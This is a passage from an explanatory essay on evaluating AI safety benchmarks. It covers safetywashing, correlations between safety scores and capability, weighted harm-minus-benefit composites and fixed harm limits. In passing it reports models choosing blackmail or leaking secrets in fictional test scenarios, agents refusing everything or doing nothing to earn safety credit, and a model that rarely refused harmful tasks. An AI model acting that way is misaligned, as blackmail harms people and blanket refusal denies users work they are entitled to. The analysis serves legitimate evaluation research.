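| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI (disutility) | not harming other characters | −0.50 |
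| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with ability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. They noticed that ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves, but they warn against assuming that this distinction will always predict whether a benchmark correlates with ability.

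Because ETHICS scores correlate with ability, adding one to an ability score mostly counts ability twice. A reversed WMDP score falls as ability rises, so adding it to an ability score nearly cancels the two out, and a model that is neither knowledgeable nor dangerous could do well. Ren and colleagues are right that weaponisation tests like WMDP are not prone to safetywashing, since greater ability makes the score worse, but a developer could still improve the score by releasing a weaker model.

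One of their examples is a composite that statisticians have used for decades. The *Brier score* measures how good a forecaster's probabilities are, and lower is better. For a model that is right with probability *p* when it claims to be right with probability *c*, a simple version is

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two parts. The first measures whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the second shrinks as a reasonably accurate model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and gives its confidence as 60%. It scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another is right 95% of the time but gives its confidence as 80%, so it scores 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. The second model scores better even though only the first model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the language models that Ren and colleagues studied, the Brier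 score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first part alone had a correlation of 0.20.

A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with ability. If a model gives patients fewer dangerous answers because it knows more, the patients are still safer. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Their result is a reason not to credit safety research for such gains or to expect the same models to be safer in other ways.

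A reader of *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a LessWrong forum post about the study, objected that the correlation may be the wrong statistic. A company that wants to mislead people benefits from a score that rises *a lot* with ability, and a rank correlation doesn't show how much the score rises. One of the study's co-authors replied that they had mainly wanted a standard measure for comparing benchmarks. The objection is a good one because MACHIAVELLI scores, for example, barely differed between models, so the correlation of −0.50 describes the order of nearly equal numbers.

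*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes giving a model a different personality and checking whether its safety score changes while its ability stays the same. If it does, the safety benchmark is probably measuring something besides ability.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such correlations also depend heavily on which models are studied. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. Adding newer models, for a total of 40, weakened the correlation to −0.16, though the researchers could not rule out chance as the reason for the change. They also found that models from different developers could be about equally knowledgeable but differ in safety, so ability alone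 doesn't determine how safe a model is. The figures from 2024 may not hold for the models people use now.

There is also reason to doubt that safety is a single property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that capability benchmarks with the same label tend to rank models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often don't. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. One underlying trait explained 47% of the variation in results, and three traits explained 77%. One of the three was how strictly a model refuses requests. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging the eight scores would partly cancel out these differences and give a strict model and a lenient one similar marks.

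### Subtracting harm from benefit

The simplest composite score that includes benefit is benefit − *w* × harm, where *w* is the number of units of benefit that one unit of harm cancels out. Suppose system P has a benefit of 80 and a harm of 40, Q has 60 and 15, and R has 50 and 20.

| System | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.8 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (80, 40) | 80 | 60 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
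| Q (60, 15) | 60 | 52.5 | 48 | 45 | 30 |
| R (50, 20) | 50 | 40 | 34 | 30 | 10 |

P leads Q by 20 − 25*w*, so P is ahead if *w* is below 0.8 and Q if it is above. Someone who published only the scores for *w* = 0.5 would show P winning, though a modest change in the weight would reverse the result. Q leads R by 10 + 5*w*, which is positive whenever *w* is zero or more. Q is both more useful and less harmful, so nobody who counts harm as bad or neutral could prefer R. As in the partial orderings described earlier, only some comparisons depend on the weight.

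The choice of weight may matter less in many real comparisons than it does between P and Q. In the MACHIAVELLI results, the agent trained only for points had about 2 more points than the agent with the artificial conscience, and about 56 more violations. The agent trained only for points scores higher overall only if *w* is below roughly 0.036, and few people who care about the violations would choose a weight that low.

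A weight also has no meaning without the units. If an evaluator measured the same harms in units half as large, P's harm would be 80 and Q's 30, and their ranking would reverse at *w* = 0.4. Evaluators can easily overlook this when the scores are percentages, which seem to share a scale. In MACHIAVELLI, 100% of the points means a perfect game, while a violation score of 100 means as many violations as an agent playing at random.

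A plain average also has weights, because it counts every test equally. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the organisation's Risk Index averages six tests of current models into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One test is MACHIAVELLI, another measures how useful a model is at answering dual-use biology questions, and a third measures overconfidence on difficult academic questions. A model can therefore offset being more helpful with hazardous biology by being less overconfident on academic questions. The index is convenient for comparing models roughly, but a biosecurity official should look at the biology test.

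### What a single score gains and loses

The best argument for a composite score is that it penalises harmful progress. If the score subtracts harm with weight *w* = 1, a change to P that adds 10 units of benefit and 15 of harm lowers its score by 5. A developer competing on the score therefore has a reason not to make the change.

However, a system with enough benefit can offset the penalty for harm. If a new version of P doubles both benefit and harm, to 160 and 80, its score at *w* = 1 doubles from 40 to 80. That might be the right result for an ability such as finding software flaws, because the benefit of repairs could outweigh the harm from attacks. But few people would accept that better poetry and cheaper programming make up for help with biological weapons.

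A developer may also find an easy way to lower the harm term. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) notes that on ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, an agent that does nothing gets a perfect safety score and almost no credit for helpfulness. If *w* were high, that agent would get the best composite score. Harmless versions of the harmful tasks, like those in AgentHarm, can expose an agent that refuses everything, provided that failing them lowers its score enough.

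Some composite scores reward a system that doesn't distinguish safe behavior from unsafe. On the test of judging other agents' records, the main score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 out of 1, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. Such a program would be useless as a monitor because it would raise an alarm at every harmless action.

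Supporters of a composite can also argue that it makes value judgements visible. Readers can dispute a published *w*, whereas people given two separate numbers will weigh them privately, perhaps without noticing. This is a real advantage, though an unexplained average lacks it. But much of the judgement lies in the definition of harm, where few readers will look for it. For example, accepting *w* = 1 for MACHIAVELLI also means treating a lie and a killing as equal violations.

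If people disagree about the weight, an evaluator can still use a composite and publish the ranking for a range of weights, as in the example of the three towns. The evaluator can also reveal hidden trade-offs fairly easily by printing the components next to the total. Newspapers and advertisements will still tend to quote the total, so the components will mainly help readers who would have been careful anyway.

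Concealed ability is harder to fix with a single score. An evaluator could measure compliance with an attacker's best prompts, but the result would be little more than an ability score, as with the propensity scale discussed earlier.

A ranking by harm could also help people who want to misuse AI find the most dangerous systems. A criminal who read the original AgentHarm results would have learned that Mistral Large 2 hardly ever refused harmful tasks and did them well. Separate scores could help him more than a composite that subtracts harm from benefit, because they show more clearly which models would be most useful to him if he got past the refusals.

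That worry isn't a strong reason to prefer the composite, though. Running the public part of AgentHarm on GPT-4o cost about $1 to $4 in 2024, so a criminal could have run the test himself, while a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils would probably rely on published results. The worry is more serious for abilities that few people can test, such as help with biological weapons. For those, evaluators could give the detailed scores to developers and regulators and publish only whether a model passed.

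### Separate scores and fixed limits

Instead of subtracting harm, an evaluator can set a pass mark, which is the most harm she will accept, and rank the systems that stay within it by benefit alone. With a limit of 30, P is excluded and Q ranks first. With a limit of 40, P just qualifies and ranks first, and with a limit of 10 no system qualifies.

Benchmarks for agents already use such limits. *Trust and Task Completion* describes ST-WebAgentBench, which counts a task as done only if the agent broke none of the policies it had to follow. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) set a target of at most 10% for violations in a MACHIAVELLI game, and the agent's violation rate fell from 30.0% to 8.2% while it kept 76% of its reward.

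A limit suits harms that no benefit to other people could justify. It has the same form as London and Heidari's rule that an action may not push anyone below a basic minimum, however much somebody else gains. It also removes the incentive to offset more harm with more benefit. But if the limit is 40, a harm score of 40 passes and one of 41 fails, even if the difference is smaller than the measurement error. Harm below the limit doesn't affect the result, so P beats Q although it does more than twice as much harm, and the developer of P has no reason to reduce that harm.

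The limit also has to fit how much people use the system. Suppose an evaluator accepts harm in one task out of a thousand. An agent that does ten million tasks a day could then cause harm ten thousand times a day and still pass. That may be tolerable if the harm is a clumsy email, but not if it is a deleted medical record.

Reporting separate scores for harm and ability avoids both a sharp cutoff and a set weight, but readers must then weigh harm against ability themselves. A regulator who has to approve or reject a system still needs a rule, and a developer who can choose which score to advertise will choose the more flattering one.

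Evaluators can sometimes avoid the dispute about weights by using a limit and separate scores together. If a regulator sets the limit at 30 because of the damage P could do, only Q and R remain. Q is better than R on both scores, so a buyer can choose it without deciding what *w* should be.
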